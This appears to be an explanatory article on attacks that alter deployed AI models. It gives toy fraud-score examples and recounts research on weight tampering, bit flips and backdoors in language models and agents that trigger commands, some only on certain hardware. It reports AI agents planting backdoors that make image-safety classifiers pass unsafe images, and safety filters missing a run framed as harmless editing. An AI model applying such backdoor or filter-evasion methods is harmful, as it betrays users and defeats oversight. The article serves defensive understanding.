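# Attacks that alter a deployed AI model: fraud detection, medical dosing and ride-hailing

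## What does it mean to alter a deployed model?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends largely on numbers learned from data. Banks use such models to spot fraudulent payments, medical software can use them to work out a dose, and ride-hailing services use them to match cars with passengers. A deployed model is one in real use, rather than still in development or testing. When money or health depends on a model's output, some people have a motive to make that output wrong. The field of adversarial machine learning studies how they might do it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a shared vocabulary for the field on behalf of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government body for measurement and technical standards.

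People use "altering the model" for several different acts. Rewriting the model's learned numbers does alter it, but people also use the phrase for disguising a payment so that the model fails to flag it, which changes only the payment. The two attacks need different access and leave different traces, and a bank would repair the damage from each differently.

### From a payment to a decision

Suppose a customer's account sends €900 to a payee it has never paid before, from a phone the bank has no record of. The bank's software first turns the amount, time, payee, device and other details of the payment into features, which are numbers the model takes as input. The customer's average payment is €150, so the feature for relative size is 6. The features for "new payee" and "new device" are each 1, meaning yes.

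The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. With invented weights of 0.4, 1.5 and 2.0 and a constant of −5, the sum runs:

z = (0.4 × 6) + (1.5 × 1) + (2.0 × 1) − 5 = 0.9

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 0.71

The three weights and the constant are this model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its outputs. People often call all the parameters "weights". The formula is logistic regression, one of the simplest in the field. A real fraud detector uses many more features and usually combines them in a more complicated way, but its parameters serve the same purpose.

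The bank turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold, say 0.60, and its software holds every payment that scores above it. The €900 payment scored 0.71, so it waits for a human check. If the payer is the real customer, who has bought a new phone and is paying a builder's deposit, the hold is a false positive, a legitimate case wrongly flagged as malicious. A higher threshold would produce fewer false positives but let more fraud through.

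The parameters come from training. The bank gathers past payments, each labeled "fraud" or "legitimate", and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the scores fit the labels better. The weights then stay fixed while the model scores new payments. Because fraud changes, banks retrain the model on newer payments, which can include ones it has already scored, and replace the old weights. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes a typical AI system as one in which data from daily operation flows back into training.

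### Five places to attack

Suppose the €900 payment really is fraud. The thief can act at five points along the path, and in the toy model, acting at any one of them is enough.

| Where the attacker acts | What the attacker does | Score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Nothing | 0.71 | 0.60 | Held |
| Parameters | Cuts the new-device weight from 2.0 to 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 | Paid |
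| Training data | Plants records that drag the new-device weight down to 0.5 at the next retraining | 0.35 | 0.60 | Paid |
| Instructions and settings | Raises the threshold | 0.71 | 0.80 | Paid |
| Inputs | Sends €300 instead of €900 | 0.33 | 0.60 | Paid |
| Commands and outputs | Orders the payment system to release the held payment | 0.71 | 0.60 | Paid |

To change the parameters, an attacker needs write access to the file on the bank's server, the memory of the machine that runs the model, or the systems of the supplier that built it. For an outsider, this is probably the hardest access on the list to get. But the effect lasts, so every later payment from a new phone scores too low until somebody restores the original file or trains a clean replacement. This is a form of tampering, which means any unauthorised change to a model's parameters, code, instructions or settings.

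Planting a backdoor is much subtler than zeroing a weight. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. A fraud model with a well-made backdoor scores ordinary payments much as it did before, so routine accuracy checks may miss it. Attackers can plant backdoors through the training data as well as through the parameters, and retraining does not reliably remove them. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors in ready-made models survived further training by the people who adopted them.

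In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes a model's behaviour by planting data that it will later learn from. The attacker may not need a login to the bank's servers, because anyone who can make payments can create records that could enter the next training set. Controlling the labels is harder. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack "clean-label" when the attacker supplies the examples and somebody else labels them, and a fraudster outside the bank will usually be in that position. The attack has no effect until the bank retrains the model, but the damage then persists without further effort by the attacker. Going back to an older copy of the model helps only if that copy predates the planted records.

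Settings are easier to change than weights for anyone with administrator rights. An intruder or a corrupt employee can raise the threshold without changing the weights, and the new value stays until someone notices it. In a system built on a large language model (a model that generates text), the nearest equivalent is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that the software places before the user's text. Overwriting the stored prompt also takes privileged access. But outsiders can override the developer's instructions with text in a message or a web page, because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. This attack, known as prompt injection, works like a change of instructions but arrives as an input, and it generally lasts only as long as the planted text stays in the material the model is processing.

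Any customer can attempt an evasion attack, which means crafting an input that an unchanged model misjudges. The attacker can repeat the attack, but its direct effect is limited to that input, so the next person's payment gets the same score it would have got otherwise. Real cases suggest that these attacks need not be sophisticated. Vassilev and colleagues recount that ID.me, a face-verification service used by several US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks, and others used pictures or videos of other people. They also describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples, or inputs modified to mislead the model, among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the mathematical optimisation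 common in the research literature.

An evasion attack doesn't change the model when it happens, but it can change it later, through retraining. If nobody disputes the disguised payment, the bank may label it legitimate and train on it. The payment then also acts as a small poisoning attack, whether or not the thief intended one.

The last place is outside the model. A command attack sends false orders to the device or service around a model and leaves the model unchanged. At the bank, a thief with a stolen employee login releases the held payment, while the model's correct score of 0.71 remains in the log. The attacker needs whatever access genuine orders require, such as a password, a radio link or a connection between two programs. The false orders stop once the owner closes that route, but their effects may be irreversible. Retraining the model would not help, because its output was already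 correct.

### What the attacker knows

Knowing a system is different from having access to it. A former employee may remember every feature and weight but have no way to change them. Attacks are usually classified by how much the attacker knows about the target model. The attacker knows everything about it in a white-box attack, something in a grey-box attack, and nothing in a black-box attack, though a black-box attacker can often still submit inputs and see the outputs.

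White-box attacks rest on strong assumptions. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. Grey-box attacks matter for the bank because the attacker is commonly assumed to know which features the model uses. A thief who knew only that the toy model compares each payment with the customer's average would know what to change.

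A black-box attacker learns more from each attempt if the service returns its score, because the score shows whether a small change helped. A bank that only accepts or declines reveals much less, but published methods work even with only those decisions. Recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. That is a small number for an online image classifier, but probably far too many for someone testing stolen cards on a live payment system.

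An attacker can get around the problem by using a surrogate model, which is their own imitation of the target, to test attacks privately in advance. This works because an input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task. Success depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is.

### Where NIST draws the line

NIST's taxonomy separates predictive AI, such as a fraud score, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Within each, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to stop a system from working for others (an availability breakdown), to make it produce the outputs the attacker wants, such as approval of a fraudulent payment (an integrity violation), or to extract private information from it (a privacy compromise). For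 generative AI they add misuse, which means getting around the limits the owner has placed on the system.

Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker might control some of the data, labels, parameters or code. Evasion happens later, at deployment, when the attacker modifies the inputs to an existing model. Backdoors planted through data involve both stages, since the attacker has to poison the training set and later present the trigger.

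This line is less clear for a deployed model. NIST calls interference with a model's parameters "model poisoning". Its glossary places all poisoning in the training stage, but its passage on model poisoning describes attempts to modify a model that is already trained. By that description, an attacker who overwrites the weights of a working fraud detector poisons the model, even though the attack happens during deployment. Data poisoning can also begin after deployment. In the real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list, including attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, the attackers sent their material after the model's release and relied on its continual updates. A better test for a working system is whether the attack changed anything that the system keeps.

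Kiribuchi and colleagues have a different complaint, that the NIST scheme is repetitive. Model poisoning alone has three identifiers, depending on the attacker's goal and point of entry. They instead sort attacks by technique, into eleven types. This is easier to use and more relevant to the question of what an attacker altered.

Neither complaint addresses the largest gap in NIST's taxonomy, which is deliberate. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform around a model to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. Those would cover a stolen login used to release a payment and, most likely, a raised threshold. Researchers have also tended to focus on other kinds of attack. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2023) gathered 52 papers on security threats, of which 30 concerned attacks on models, 15 attacks on data and only 7 attacks on the wider system.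 That count is some years old, and attention has been shifting. In November 2026, NIST released a draft successor to the taxonomy (NIST, 2026), open for comment until December 18. It focuses on agentic systems, in which a model's outputs directly trigger actions.

### One phrase for five acts

Popular accounts tend to group all five places together as "manipulating the model", and even specialists' publicity blurs them. The headline of a January 2024 NIST news release referred to attacks that "manipulate behavior of AI systems", and the release covered both poisoning, which alters the model, and evasion, which leaves it unchanged. InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning*, an article for software developers, is about data poisoning, which NIST classes separately from model poisoning.

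Some cases are hard to classify even with careful terms. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of recorded AI incidents, describes users who filed masses of false complaints against TikTok creators from minority groups so that the moderation algorithm would remove the creators' posts. The algorithm worked as designed on dishonest inputs. Hoffmann classes this as misuse and reserves "attack" for cyberattacks on the system, but by the five places it is an attack on the inputs.

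People often cite three cases together as proof that attackers can turn a working AI model against the people who rely on it. Researchers have got fraudulent transactions past the kind of detection models that banks use. Security specialists have shown that an attacker could make certain insulin pumps deliver a dangerous dose. In September 2022, dozens of cars from the ride-hailing service Yandex Taxi converged on one part of Moscow and jammed the traffic. The question in each case is what the attacker altered: the parameters, the training data, the instructions or settings, the inputs, or the commands around the model.

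## How can an attacker change a model's parameters?

Changing the parameters alters the model more literally than attacking any of the other four places. The change can be very small. In some published experiments, flipping one bit was enough, and in others the attackers edited less than 0.03% of the weights.

### One weight in a fraud score

Another toy fraud model of the same kind also has three inputs. A payment is twice the customer's usual amount, so the first input is 2. It goes to a new recipient at night, so the other two inputs are 1. The weights are 1.5, 2.0 and 0.5, the constant, or bias, is −4, and the bank blocks any payment that scores above 0.5.

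z = (1.5 × 2) + (2.0 × 1) + (0.5 × 1) − 4 = 1.5

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.82

The bank blocks the payment. An intruder then sets the new-recipient weight to zero. The sum drops to −0.5 and the score to 0.38, so the payment goes through.

A payment with all three inputs at zero has a sum of −4 and a score of 0.02 both before and after the edit. The edit doesn't change the score of any payment to a familiar recipient, because the altered weight multiplies an input of zero. An engineer who tests the model on a few routine payments will see the same scores as before.

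A full accuracy test may also fail to reveal the edit. As an invented example, suppose the bank tests the model on 10,000 past payments, of which 50 are fraudulent. The original model blocks 40 of the frauds and wrongly blocks 60 legitimate payments, so it makes 70 errors and is 99.3% accurate. The edited model lets through 15 more frauds, but it also stops blocking 25 legitimate payments to new recipients. It makes 60 errors, so accuracy rises to 99.4%. Because fraud is rare, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much of it a model catches. A bank that tracked the share of fraud caught would see it fall from 80% to 50%.

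A backdoor would also get past that check. Suppose the attacker leaves the three weights alone and adds a fourth input with a weight of −5. This input is 1 when a payment carries a trigger, which is a signal the attacker chose, and 0 otherwise. The payment above would score 0.03 if it carried the trigger. Scores for payments without the trigger don't change, so the test won't reveal the backdoor unless the test data happen to contain the trigger.

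An engineer would spot an extra input in a model this small, but a large neural network has more room to hide one. It computes many weighted sums, known as neurons, in successive layers. Some neurons do almost nothing on ordinary inputs, and an attacker can repurpose them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes detection as inherently hard because backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions.

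### Four routes to the weights

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Does the stored file change after delivery? | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the stored file | Write access to the storage or the update system | Yes | Until someone restores a clean copy |
| Edit the weights in memory | Control of the running program or its machine | No | Until the software reloads the model |
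| Supply a compromised model | None at the victim's end, but the victim has to choose the model | No, it was bad on arrival | Until the victim switches to another model |
| Flip bits in memory | The ability to run a program on the same hardware | No | Until the software reloads the model |

A deployed model is usually stored on disk as an ordinary file that the software loads when it starts, so anyone who can overwrite the file can replace the model. An outsider might get that access by stealing an administrator's password or breaking into the system that delivers updates. An insider may already have it, as in the Two Sigma case covered in the next section. Replacing the file changes its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, but this reveals the replacement only if somebody recorded the original hash and checks the file against it.

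Models inside phone apps are more exposed because the model file sits on a device that the developer doesn't control. In 2021, Yuanchun Li and colleagues published DeepPayload, a method for adding a backdoor to such a model without its training data or source code. They unpacked the model file, inserted a small trigger detector and a switch beside the existing network, and repacked the file. The backdoor responded to its trigger 93.5% of the time. The researchers found 54 vulnerable apps on Google Play, but an attacker would still have to get an altered copy of an app onto a victim's phone.

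DeepPayload leaves the original weights unchanged and alters the computational graph, the list of operations that the software performs with those weights. *ShadowLogic*, a 2025 paper, describes the same kind of attack on large language models. A trigger phrase at the start of a prompt switches on an extra operation that removes the model's safeguards. Both attacks count as tampering, but someone who compared only the weights could miss them.

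While a model runs, the computer holds a copy of its weights in working memory or in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models. An intruder who controls the program can change that copy without changing the saved model file, so the file's hash will still match. The change is lost when the software reloads the model, so the intruder has to keep access or regain it to make the change again.

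### Flipping a single bit

An attacker may be able to change memory without permission to write to it. Working memory holds each bit as an electric charge in a cell. A program that repeatedly reads the same rows of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a bit there flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Security researchers call this Rowhammer. It matters most when strangers share a machine, as they often do in cloud computing.

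The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for its sign, eight for an exponent E and 23 for a fraction f. Its value, leaving aside the sign and some special cases, is:

value = (1 + f) × 2^(E − 127)

For 0.5, the fraction is zero and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, which is 254, so the value becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. If this happened to the night weight in the toy fraud score, the bank would block every payment made at night, and staff would notice within hours.

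The same flip on the new-recipient weight is far more useful to a thief. That weight is 2.0, so E is 128, or 10000000 in binary. Flipping the top bit makes E zero, and because the fraction is also zero, the computer reads the weight as exactly 0, which is the edit that let the payment through.

Early research on bit flips in neural networks was mostly about sabotage. In 2019 Sanghyun Hong and colleagues studied 19 image classifiers and found that most had at least one parameter in which flipping a single bit cut accuracy by more than 90%. Weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers are less vulnerable because they have no exponent for a flipped bit to increase. But the same year, Adnan Siraj Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan used a search to find the most damaging bits in a classifier with such weights. Flipping 13 of its 93 million bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing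 among 1,000 categories.

Two studies from 2025 made the threat more practical. One of them, GPUHammer, by Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto, reported the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU, eight of them on an A6000. A single flip in the exponent of one weight cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. In their scenario, the attacker runs an ordinary program on the GPU that the victim is using. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits but slows the GPU somewhat.

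OneFlip, by Xiang Li and colleagues, plants a backdoor by flipping one bit. The flip makes one weight in the classifier's last layer moderately larger than its neighbours. The researchers then compute a faint image pattern that strongly activates the neuron feeding that weight. The backdoor worked on an average of 99.6% of images with this pattern, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06%. The attacker has to know the model's weights, share a machine with it, and find a memory cell that flips in the right place.

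The researchers ran all these experiments on their own equipment. If a bank runs its fraud model on its own servers, outsiders have little chance to hammer the memory, so this attack seems a more realistic threat to models on shared cloud machines.

### Supplying a compromised model

An attacker can also publish a modified copy of a model and wait for victims to download it, which requires no access to their computers. Companies and individuals often download open-weight models, whose parameters the developer has published, from public sites such as Hugging Face. Many of the copies on these sites are variants that someone other than the developer has modified.

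Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* on a multi-year programme on backdoors in AI models, run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. They call standard AI supply chains a major vulnerability, because no single organisation can practically vet all the public datasets and ready-made models it relies on. A bank can avoid the public sites by training its own fraud model on its own payments, but if it buys scores from a vendor, it has to trust the vendor's copy of the model.

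In a public demonstration in 2023, the company Mithril Security edited an open language model, GPT-J-6B, to state one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, as *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks. Other researchers have since used similar edits to plant false facts in medical language models.

The supply of modified models has grown a lot since then. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. Abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse requests by finding the direction in its weights that carries refusal and subtracting it. Individuals upload most of these models, and some have been downloaded millions of times. In *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, Schneier (2026) quotes a warning from the security firm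 ProjectDiscovery that any open model with edited weights can carry a backdoor and still pass its evaluations, though this doesn't mean that any of the 9,000 has one.

An attacker can change a model's parameters by poisoning its training data, without editing the weights directly. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained from scratch on data containing 0.1% malicious text. Further training on clean data then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. The attack still worked some of the time when the malicious share fell to 0.0005%, and it succeeded more often on larger models.

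Smaller-scale training after the original developer has finished also gives attackers an opening. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes supply-chain attacks on coding agents at this stage, in which poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. A month earlier, the security firm Pillar Security exposed another backdoor in open-weight language models, BadEngram, according to *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (The Datatech Times, 2026).

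### Seven neurons

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft used a method they call Lazarus to show how little an attacker has to change to control an agent. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The researchers looked in the model's last layer for dormant neurons, which they could switch off with almost no effect on the model's ordinary predictions. They then rewrote one dormant neuron for each token of the command they wanted the agent to issue.

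Every neuron in that layer has a gate, which computes a weighted sum z of the model's internal state and passes on:

gate output = z / (1 + e^(−z))

When z is −10, the output is about −0.0005 and the neuron contributes almost nothing. When z is 10, the output is almost exactly 10. The researchers chose weights that keep z strongly negative on ordinary text and make it positive only when the trigger has appeared and the model has written the earlier tokens of the command. The neuron then pushes the model hard towards the next token, and the neurons fire one after another until the command is complete.

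Zeng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one neuron per token is enough. Their proof that the edit also leaves ordinary behaviour nearly unchanged assumes that the model's internal state differs cleanly between contexts with and without the trigger. They tested this by training simple classifiers to tell the two apart, and the classifiers often could. When the edit was computed directly from a formula, it sometimes disturbed ordinary predictions quite badly. Training only the edited neurons for a few hundred more steps removed most of the disturbance.

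One attack on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, edited seven of the roughly 12,000 neurons in the model's last layer, using 23 example sessions. The edited model predicted the whole command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the ordinary ones. The attack was harder on Qwen3.6-27B, where editing six neurons gave 51% success with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393.

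Zeng and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call the backdoor "invisible to benchmarks". The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and two edited versions completed 37 each. Each model attempted each task only once, so the gap could easily be due to chance. A user who had never tested the original would also have no score to compare with.

The success rates may overstate how often the attack would work in practice. They come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers supplied the correct earlier tokens and checked whether the model predicted the next one. An agent acting freely might go wrong before finishing the command. The method also depends on each agent's command format. One edit of Qwen, trained to work across several agents, produced the exact action 26% and 75% of the time on two agents whose formats were used in training, and 40% of the time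 on one whose format was not.

At least one demonstration has used a running agent. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, edited ten neurons in the Nemotron model and set it to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then a routine error message from the server triggered the model to issue a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

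The attacker in this work can modify the checkpoint before the victim deploys it but has no control over the victim's software, instructions or computer. Such an attacker could be a stranger who uploads a model or an employee with write access to one. The damage depends on the agent's permissions more than on the size of the edit, since a command of a few tokens can fetch a much longer program. No real-world abuse was known when Microsoft published the method, according to 송's (2026) Korean news report, *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다*.

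### AI agents that edit weights

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the idea behind Lazarus in February 2026, when it discovered that it could edit dormant neurons one by one and chain them together. Human researchers then spent months formalising and testing the method.

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do nearly all the work of an attack. They gave the agents an open vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, and told them to make it produce a chosen output whenever an image contained a hidden pattern. The agents had to design both the pattern and the edit to the model's weights. They could inspect the weights, run the model a limited number of times and submit attempts to a scoring program, but the rules prohibited training and automated search. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look up earlier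 attacks.

Dabholkar and colleagues targeted five models. Three judge whether images are safe to publish, and the attack aimed to make them pass unsafe ones. The other two read text in images, and the attack aimed to make them return a fixed string instead of the correct answer. The pattern could change each pixel by at most 4 levels on the usual 256-level scale, which is too little for people to see. They count an attack as successful when the pattern changes the model's answer to the one the attacker wants.

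| Model | Agent | Weights changed | Share of the model | Success rate across benchmarks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (image safety) | Opus 5.5 | 23,757 | 0.003% | 93–98% | $23 |
| QwenGuard (image safety) | Opus 5.5 | 712,463 | 0.019% | at least 98% | $15 |
| QwenGuard (image safety) | Mythos 5.2 | 859,668 | 0.023% | at least 98% | $19 |
| ShieldGemma 2 (image safety) | Opus 5.5 | 632,831 | 0.015% | at least 98% | $10 |
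| ShieldGemma 2 (image safety) | Mythos 5.2 | 13,829 | 0.0003% | at least 98% | $29 |
| PaliGemma (reading text) | Opus 5.5 | 404,113 | 0.014% | 100% | $10 |
| Qwen2-VL (reading text) | Opus 5.5 | 57,447 | 0.003% | 78–100% | $21 |

The runs on the image-safety models took between 1 and 2.5 hours. Anthropic's safety filters stopped another run, with Mythos 5.2 on LlavaGuard, before it finished. The filters did not stop the other runs, perhaps because the researchers had presented the task as harmless weight editing.

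In most of the edits, some altered weights detect the pattern in the image, others carry the signal through the network, and the rest force the answer. To avoid disturbing normal behaviour, the agents tended to reuse neurons that were inactive on ordinary images, much as Lazarus does. Mythos 5.2 found a more efficient way to attack ShieldGemma 2. It edited the part of the model that processes images so that, when the pattern was present, the rest of the model received the equivalent of a blank grey picture. The unedited part then correctly classified the blank picture as safe.

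The lowest success rate, 78%, was for Qwen2-VL reading scanned receipts. The attack worked every time on images of fairly normal proportions but only 55% of the time on tall, narrow ones. When it failed, the model still never returned the right answer, only a garbled version of the attacker's string.

On ordinary images, the edited image-safety models scored within 0.02 of the originals. This is weaker evidence of preserved performance on PolicyShiftBench, one of the three image-safety benchmarks, because the original models scored only about 0.5 on it and so had less performance to lose. The evidence is stronger for the models that read text. PaliGemma scored 0.96 on a set of document questions both before and after the edit.

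Dabholkar and colleagues assume that the attacker uploads the edited model to a public site, or that an intruder or employee swaps it into a working system. They tested the edited models only in a laboratory, on benchmark images. Their main contribution is probably the low price. Each run cost less than $30, whereas planting a backdoor used to require some expertise in training neural networks.

### Same file, different machine

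A model can behave differently on two computers even when its weight files have the same hash, so a company that tests a downloaded model on one computer may miss an attack that appears on another. *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the blockchain security company CertiK, describes such a model. The researchers connected it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and typed a greeting. The agent opened the Calculator app when the model ran on an Apple Mac, but only answered politely when it ran on a remote NVIDIA A100 GPU. The weight files had matching hashes, and the model contained no instruction to check which machine it was on.

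The difference came from very small numbers. The model stores its weights in a 16-bit format whose smallest ordinary positive number is 2^(−126). Some hardware and software handle even smaller values, called subnormals, differently. CertiK's researchers doubled 4,096 values, each either 2^(−130) or −2^(−130), on both machines. The A100 always gave the correct answer, while the Mac always returned zero.

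An error of that size would normally be harmless, but the researchers trained a gate inside an Alibaba Qwen model to depend on it. They first taught the model to request a tool, then trained the gate to suppress the request. The gate works on the A100, where the tiny value survives, but on the Mac the value becomes zero, so the gate stops working and the model requests the tool. *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the same approach can make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

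The attacker has to supply the weights and guess what hardware the victim will use, and the victim has to let the agent run commands. CertiK showed the attack on its own set-up, with a harmless app as the payload. A matching hash offers no protection, because it shows only that the file hasn't changed since the attacker finished with it. Digital signatures have the same limit if the attacker signed the file.

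In June, before CertiK's work, *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) described a similar backdoor triggered by the machine that runs the model. It uses two small sets of added weights, one to amplify the numerical differences between machines and the other to tie the result to malicious behaviour. The attack needed no particular input and worked on Qwen3-4B across chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and Alibaba. In one test, it made the model write code with exploitable security flaws on the chosen machine only. Researchers have also built models that pass inspection and acquire a working backdoor only when the user's own software compiles them to run faster on a particular chip.

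## Has anyone altered a working model for gain?

The best-documented case outside the laboratory of someone changing a working model's parameters happened at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that uses computer models to choose its trades. Between November 2021 and August 2023, an employee made dozens of unauthorised changes to 14 models while the firm was trading on them. Some funds gained over $400 million more than they should have, and others made about $165 million less. US authorities allege that the employee, Jian Wu, did it to increase his pay. Wu has denied responsibility for the losses, and no trial has been reported.

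The person who made the changes could already write to the database where the firm kept the numbers. The changes didn't require any of researchers' weight-editing methods, and they involved no backdoor or trigger.

### A database that many people could edit

Two Sigma's researchers build models that forecast the prices of shares and other securities. The firm approved each model before releasing it for trading, but it had moved parameters produced by machine learning into a database that many employees could write to. Any of them could change how an approved model behaved without changing its code. A bank would have the same problem if it restricted access to its fraud-scoring program but kept the weights in a shared spreadsheet.

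By 2019, employees had warned Two Sigma that many staff had unrestricted access to the database, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma quant charged with fraud by federal prosecutors* (2025). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, later found that the firm took four years to deal with the problem.

In 2022 the firm began using tickets, which are logged requests, to track parameter changes, but employees kept their write access. Someone who wanted to hide a change could still make it without filing a ticket, and the unauthorised changes went on until August 2023. A database that rejected any change without a second person's approval would have been much harder to get around.

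### What decorrelation does

Many of the changes set "decorrelation" parameters to zero. Decorrelation removes the part of a new model's forecast that repeats what an investment firm's other models already forecast, because the firm has little use for the repetition.

Two Sigma's formulas are proprietary, but a toy version shows the principle. Suppose the firm's existing models forecast that a share will rise by 2.0%, and a new model forecasts 1.8%. Past data show that the new model's forecasts tend to move with the old ones, by 0.8 points for every point. The overlap is therefore:

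overlap = 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6

The firm subtracts the overlap, multiplied by a decorrelation parameter d:

contribution = 1.8 − (d × 1.6)

The new model contributes 0.2 points when d is 1 and the full 1.8 points when d is 0, most of which the firm has already counted.

The multiplier of 0.8 comes from a standard formula. It is the covariance of the two forecasts (a measure of how far they move together) divided by the variance of the old forecast (a measure of how much that forecast moves by itself). If b is the multiplier, then:

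covariance(new − b × old, old) = covariance(new, old) − b × variance(old) = 0

So with d at 1, what remains of the new forecast has no correlation with the old one.

Now suppose the firm adds the forecasts together and buys $1 million of the share for every percentage point.

| Decorrelation parameter | New model's contribution | Combined forecast | Purchase | Gain or loss if the share moves 3% | Part credited to the new model |
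|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 points | 2.2% | $2.2 million | $66,000 | $6,000 |
| 0 | 1.8 points | 3.8% | $3.8 million | $114,000 | $54,000 |

With the parameter at zero, the firm buys 73% more of the share without having learned anything new about it. The firm makes more money if the share rises and loses more if it falls. The new model also appears to earn nine times as much when the forecast is right, because its results include what the existing models were already contributing. A researcher whose bonus depends on the performance of his own models would benefit from that even if the firm did not.

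The SEC describes much the same effect in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), its summary of its civil case against Wu. It alleges that Wu said the models produced unique forecasts when his changes made them effectively replicate those of other Two Sigma models, and that the firm traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had not intended as a result.

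The toy example also helps explain why some funds gained. A bigger bet on a good forecast makes more money, and Two Sigma's existing forecasts were presumably good on average. But funds follow different strategies, and the extra trades hurt some of them. The gains mostly went to different investors, so they did not make up for the losses. West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reports that the funds with unintended gains included some in which Two Sigma's own employees invest. It puts the gains at $450 million and the losses at $170 million, slightly more than the SEC's figures.

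A decorrelation parameter is arguably closer to a setting than to a learned weight, because a person can choose its value. But changing it altered the forecasts, and the change stayed in place until someone reversed it, so this was tampering whether the parameter counts as a setting or a weight.

### What is settled and what is alleged

The SEC settled with Two Sigma in January 2025. The SEC's findings cover the open database, the early warnings, the failed procedure and the unauthorised changes. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, and it voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. The settlement is good evidence that the changes happened, because Two Sigma had its own records and had told investors about them in October 2023. But Wu was not a party to the settlement, so it proves nothing about his intentions.

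The claims against Wu himself are allegations. In September 2025 the SEC sued him, and federal prosecutors announced his indictment for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu waited until the firm had approved and released his models, then secretly changed their parameters. He also allegedly tested models on data that gave a misleading picture of how they would perform after release. The firm paid him about $23 million for 2022. The prosecutors say that when the firm discovered the scheme, he made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones.

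In a court filing in December 2023, long before he was charged, Wu blamed the losses on Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions. He also said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. ThinkAdvisor also reports that he put his pay at $4.2 million for 2020 and $2.8 million for 2021.

The SEC's findings support Wu's claim that controls were weak, but they don't settle whether colleagues routinely did the same thing. A tolerated habit would look much less like fraud. The alleged cover-up is probably the most important point against him, since someone following common practice would have little reason to hide it. The jump in his pay fits the prosecutors' account but is weaker evidence, because a researcher with an honestly successful model could also have had a very good year.

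It is less clear how the firm found the changes. West Side Spirit traces Wu's downfall to January 2023, when an anonymous user of the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu posted a chart showing a quantitative researcher's pay reaching $23.5 million. The post went viral, and people in the industry guessed that it came from someone at Two Sigma. But the firm suspended Wu seven months later, so the post and the suspension may be unrelated.

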